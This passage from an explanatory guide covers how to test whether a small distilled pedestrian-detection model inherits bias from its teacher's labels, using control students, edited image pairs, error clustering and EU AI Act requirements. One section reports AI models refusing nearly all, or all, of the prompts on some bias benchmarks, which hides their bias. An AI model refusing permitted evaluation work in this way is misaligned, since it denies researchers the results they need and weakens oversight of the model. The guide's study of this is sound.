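FHIBE would meet only some of the robot company's needs. Everyone in it is between 18 and 75, so the company couldn't use it to check whether the student misses children. The researchers also painted over bystanders who hadn't consented, so the scenes are less crowded than a busy pavement. The company could use FHIBE to check whether accuracy differs by skin tone or ancestry, but it would need its own photographs to test the student on children and crowds.

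### Was it the teacher?

Once a test has found an error, the company needs to know where it came from, because better labels won't help a student that is simply too small. A first step is to measure how many errors the student and teacher share. Suppose both are 90% accurate on 1,000 reference images, so each makes 100 errors, and 80 of those are on the same images. They are both right on 880 images and both wrong on 80, so they match on 96%. Two models with unrelated errors would match on 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1, or 82%. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement corrected for chance, is therefore

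κ = (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.78

With more than two classes, the company should also count how often the two models give the same wrong answer, because they can both mislabel an image in unrelated ways. Kappa is hard to interpret when the models' accuracies differ. A student that is 80% accurate and repeats all the teacher's errors has a kappa of only 0.62, so the company should also report the share of the teacher's errors that the student repeats.

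Both models may fail on the same images because those images are hard, so a high kappa doesn't prove that the student inherited its errors. Control students can separate the two explanations. Suppose the company trains three students of the same size on the same photographs, each with labels from a different source, and all three are 90% accurate.

| Source of the student's labels | Teacher A's 100 errors that the student repeats | Kappa with Teacher A |
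|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 80 | 0.78 |
| Teacher B | 60 | 0.56 |
| People | 50 | 0.44 |

The student trained on human labels never saw Teacher A's labels but still repeats 50 of Teacher A's errors, so about 50 probably come from hard images or the limits of a small model. Teacher B's student repeats 10 more, which suggests that both teachers make those mistakes. The remaining 20 seem to be particular to Teacher A. If the company used only Teacher B's student as a control, it would wrongly conclude that labels explain just 20 of the errors. These are net counts that vary between training runs, so each student needs several runs.

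The same comparison works for gaps between groups. If the distilled student misses 12% of children and 5% of adults, and the control student misses 9% and 5%, the gap is 7 points for the distilled student and 4 for the control, so the teacher's labels account for about 3 points. An estimate made without a control can badly overstate the teacher's influence, as with the student whose preference for pandas was 24 points above chance but only 10 above its control.

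The company can train a control student on human labels without having people label the full dataset. It can have people label 5,000 training photographs, then train one student on those labels and another on the teacher's labels for the same photographs. Any difference between the two students comes from the labels. A comparison this small will tend to exaggerate the harm from random errors, which average out with more data, and may understate the harm from systematic ones.

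Researchers can also look for a bias inside the model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, argue that tests of a model's answers show that a bias exists but not which component is most sensitive to changes. They asked models whether a photograph showed, say, a male nurse, then swapped the gender in the question and replaced the internal numbers at one layer with a blend of those from both questions. The layers that process language generally affected the answer most. But a layer's effect on the answer poorly predicted how much the bias would fall when they intervened on that layer. Across six layers of one model, the two correlated only weakly (r = 0.33), and the layer with the second-largest effect gave almost no reduction. Their test also changes the question and not the person in the picture. A control student is a more direct way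 to find out whether a teacher's labels caused an error.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Small gaps between groups are hard to detect in ordinary photographs because the people in them also differ in clothing, pose and surroundings. An edited image pair changes one attribute, such as skin tone, and keeps everything else fixed. Suppose the company makes 500 such pairs. The detector finds the person in both versions of 440 pairs, in neither version of 25, in only the lighter-skinned version of 25, and in only the darker-skinned version of 10. The miss rates are 7% for lighter skin and 10% for darker skin. Because the pairs match, the 3-point gap has a margin of error of about 2.3 points. With 500 separate photographs per group, the margin would be about 3.5 points, and the company couldn't rule out chance.

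That precision depends on the editor changing only the attribute. An image generator asked to make someone older might also change their clothes. A stable answer also doesn't mean that the model is fair. Jung and colleagues trained a hair-colour classifier to ignore edits of apparent sex, and it ended up with a wider gap between men and women.

Another way to control the comparison is to build scenes from parts. In *Melange*, Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026) generated a background and two characters separately, then combined them into 126,400 pictures. The characters differ in one attribute, such as religion or disability, and match on age, gender and race unless one of those is being tested. Each picture comes with a question that can't be answered from the picture, such as which of two people is the secretary. The fairness score is the share of answers in which the model declines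 to choose.

All 23 models tested scored lower on pictures than on written versions of the same scenarios, by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models did choose, they picked the stereotyped answer about three quarters of the time.

This last result depends on careful scoring. Half the questions reverse the stereotyped answer, for example by asking who chaired the board instead of who was the secretary. If the scoring program counts "the woman" as the stereotyped answer to both kinds of question, a model that follows the stereotype every time will score about 50%.

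A high fairness score can also be misleading, since a model may decline to choose between the two people only because it can't tell them apart. Rezaei and colleagues therefore checked whether models could identify the attributes, and the models did so with 90% to 95% accuracy. This check matters even more for small students, which are worse than their teachers at recognising what is in an image, so a student might look fairer than its teacher only because it can't recognise a headscarf.

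### Finding failures that have no name

Everything so far tests groups and attributes that somebody listed in advance. To find others, the company can search the student's mistakes for patterns:

1. Run the student on the reference photographs and mark every mistake.
2. Use an image encoder to group similar photographs, and rank the groups by error rate.
3. Have people look at the worst groups and describe what the photographs have in common.
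4. Collect new photographs that fit each description, and test the student on those.

The fourth step matters because a search through hundreds of groups will always find some with many errors by chance. If people describe one group as "cyclists behind parked vans" and the student also does badly on new photographs of such cyclists, the company has found a real weakness and can add it to its list.

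The search can group photographs only by differences the encoder represents, so an encoder from outside the teacher's model family is better. Looking through photographs on which the distilled and control students disagree also helps, and doesn't require reference labels.

Some failures appear only when the student is in use. The company should test the exact version that runs on the robot, with the robot's own camera and cut-off score, in rain and at dusk as well as in good light. Wang cites a study of distilled programming models that kept their conventional accuracy, but adversarial attacks caused a performance drop up to 285% greater.

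Even extensive testing will miss a trait that nobody thought to test for and that leaves no pattern in the reference photographs. Tests can also miss rare failures by chance, as an audit of the labels can. Unforeseen traits are a smaller problem for a detector, which can only output boxes and class names, than for a student that writes text. If the student writes text, people can read a random sample of its answers next to a control student's and note any differences, without deciding beforehand what to look for.

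### When a bias test measures something else

A model's answers can differ between men and women even if the model doesn't use gender. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can this person work independently?" for 80% of photographs with a laptop and 40% of those without, regardless of the person's gender. If laptops appear in 60% of the men's photographs and 30% of the women's, the model answers "yes" for 64% of the men and 52% of the women, a 12-point gap that comes entirely from the laptops.

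Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, found this problem in four widely used benchmarks. They trained classifiers to guess a person's gender from the rest of the photograph, using sets with equal numbers of men and women. Classifiers given only a list of the objects in the photograph were right 71% to 81% of the time. Those given the photograph with the person blacked out were right 58% to 66% of the time.

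They then altered the photographs in ways that left the person's gender recognisable and measured bias again. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the bias score by 20% on average for LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions, and by 17% for a version of CLIP. Across all the alterations, the largest changes were 175% for models that write text and 43% for versions of CLIP. Changing the brightness, which has little connection with gender in three of the four benchmarks, usually changed the score by less than 10%.

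The largest percentage changes may overstate the problem because they are relative to the original score. A gap that grows from 1 point to 2.7 has changed by 170%, though both gaps are small. The researchers left out scores below half a point for this reason. Even so, a change of a fifth can reverse the order of two models with similar scores. Bias rankings can also change with the choice of test photographs, as Ramos and colleagues found with sports scenes and guitars.

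Hirota and colleagues think a benchmark with no such features is practically impossible, and recommend reporting each bias score with how much it changes under these alterations. Testing the distilled student and the control student on the same photographs also helps, because comparing them cancels out any shared reaction to laptops, though a difference in how strongly they react would remain.

### When a model declines to answer

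Safety training can hide bias by making models refuse the prompts used to test for it. In their work on guardrails, Hirota and colleagues tried 300 prompts from each of four older benchmarks. GPT-5 refused 97% of the prompts from one benchmark, which left about nine answers for comparing women and men. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused every prompt from another. Open models also refused often: Qwen2.5-VL refused 35% to 94% of prompts, and InternVL3.5 refused 61% to 80%. A benchmark that counts refusals as unbiased answers would give some of these models nearly perfect scores.

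In the test designed to avoid refusals, models wrote stories, explained college-level terms, and answered exam questions. The exam results were more reassuring than the story results. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5's accuracy varied by only 0.50 with the user's gender and 0.36 with race. Part of any score on this scale is noise, because two samples of stories from even a completely fair model would differ a little.

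A low bias score is weak evidence that a teacher is unbiased if the teacher refused to answer many of the test questions. It may decline to guess someone's job when asked directly but still favour certain jobs when it writes the captions that the student learns from. Developers should report refusals for each group as a separate outcome, since refusing to describe one group more often than another is also a bias.

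Tests of the student should also separate questions that have enough evidence for an answer from those that don't. *FairLens* (2026), a benchmark of 69 questions about hiring, law and healthcare, makes this distinction. Refusing to answer is a failure when there is enough evidence and usually the right response when there isn't.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will soon require developers of high-risk systems to examine their labels and look for bias. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Developers must have suitable practices for collecting data and for "annotation, labelling, cleaning", among other steps. They must examine the data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. They must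 also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance.

The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative, suited to the place and the people the system is for and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". These requirements apply to test data as well as training data, so a test set that the teacher labelled would be hard to defend. Article 10 calls for special attention to bias where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as they would if a robot company kept training on its own models' labels.

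Article 10 doesn't mention teachers or distillation, and it doesn't set a maximum error rate, list of groups or sample size, or require a control student. Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the delay as one reason for amending the Act.

The amendments postponed these duties, which were originally due to start applying in August 2026. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* calls the extra time the most significant change for most businesses. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems now apply from these dates:

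- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the laws listed in Annex I already regulate.

Whether the delivery robot is high-risk depends partly on which product laws cover it. The amended Act's definition of a safety component excludes AI used solely for convenience or efficiency, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A pedestrian detector seems to meet that definition.

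Testing by group can require sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, which European privacy law protects. Age and gender aren't on the list of sensitive categories. Article 4a, which the amendments added, allows developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to find and correct bias, under conditions listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* page. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. Deletion makes it harder to repeat the test on the next version of the student, which is a practical reason to use datasets like FHIBE.

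Article 4a also lets developers of other AI systems use sensitive data in this way, but it doesn't oblige them to test for bias.

A developer may also need information from whoever supplied the teacher. The amended Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of models, tools or services that are "used or integrated" in it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. Free, open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. It isn't clear that the requirement covers a teacher that only labelled the training data and never runs in the finished product, so a company that pays for labels should ask for such terms in the contract.

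### What to record at release

Someone who later finds a fault in the student will need to know which teacher labelled its data and how, and that information is easily lost. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the original distillation data are unavailable after release and uses substitute data to repair the student. The repairs improved scores for truthfulness by 2% to 5% and for ethical judgement by 5% to 9% in distilled versions of GPT-2, an old text-only model. Such small gains are a good reason for the company to keep the labels, so that it can correct them and retrain the student.

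Wang offers a template for the statement of losses mentioned earlier. Besides the losses and the reasons for accepting them, the developer states what the student is for, which score supports the claim of success, which other abilities matter, and how they were tested under difficult conditions. The developer also states which relevant losses weren't measured and what the remaining losses mean for users. The template sets no limits on losses, because a loss that is harmless in one product may be dangerous in another.

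The template needs some additions for automated labelling. The robot company's record might include these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Teacher | Name, exact version, and any earlier model that labelled its training data |
| Prompts | The wording for every class, such as "person riding a bicycle" for cyclists |
| Thresholds | 0.2 for most classes, 0.1 for cyclists |
| Human checks | 5,400 photographs; annotators did not see the teacher's labels |
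| Test labels | Made by people; photographs not used for training or for setting thresholds |
| Control student | Same size and photographs, human labels, five training runs |
| Worst result | Missed 15 of 50 children at night (19–44%) |
| Not tested | Snow; wheelchair users at night |
| Permitted use | Daytime only |

The teacher's entry should list the earlier models used to train it, because a company that labels with OWLv2 may also be passing on OWL-ViT's mistakes. The record should also include prompts and thresholds, because changing either can remove a class from the dataset. The last entry follows from the two above it, because a robot that misses nearly a third of children at night should not operate at night until the company has fixed the detector and tested it on new photographs.
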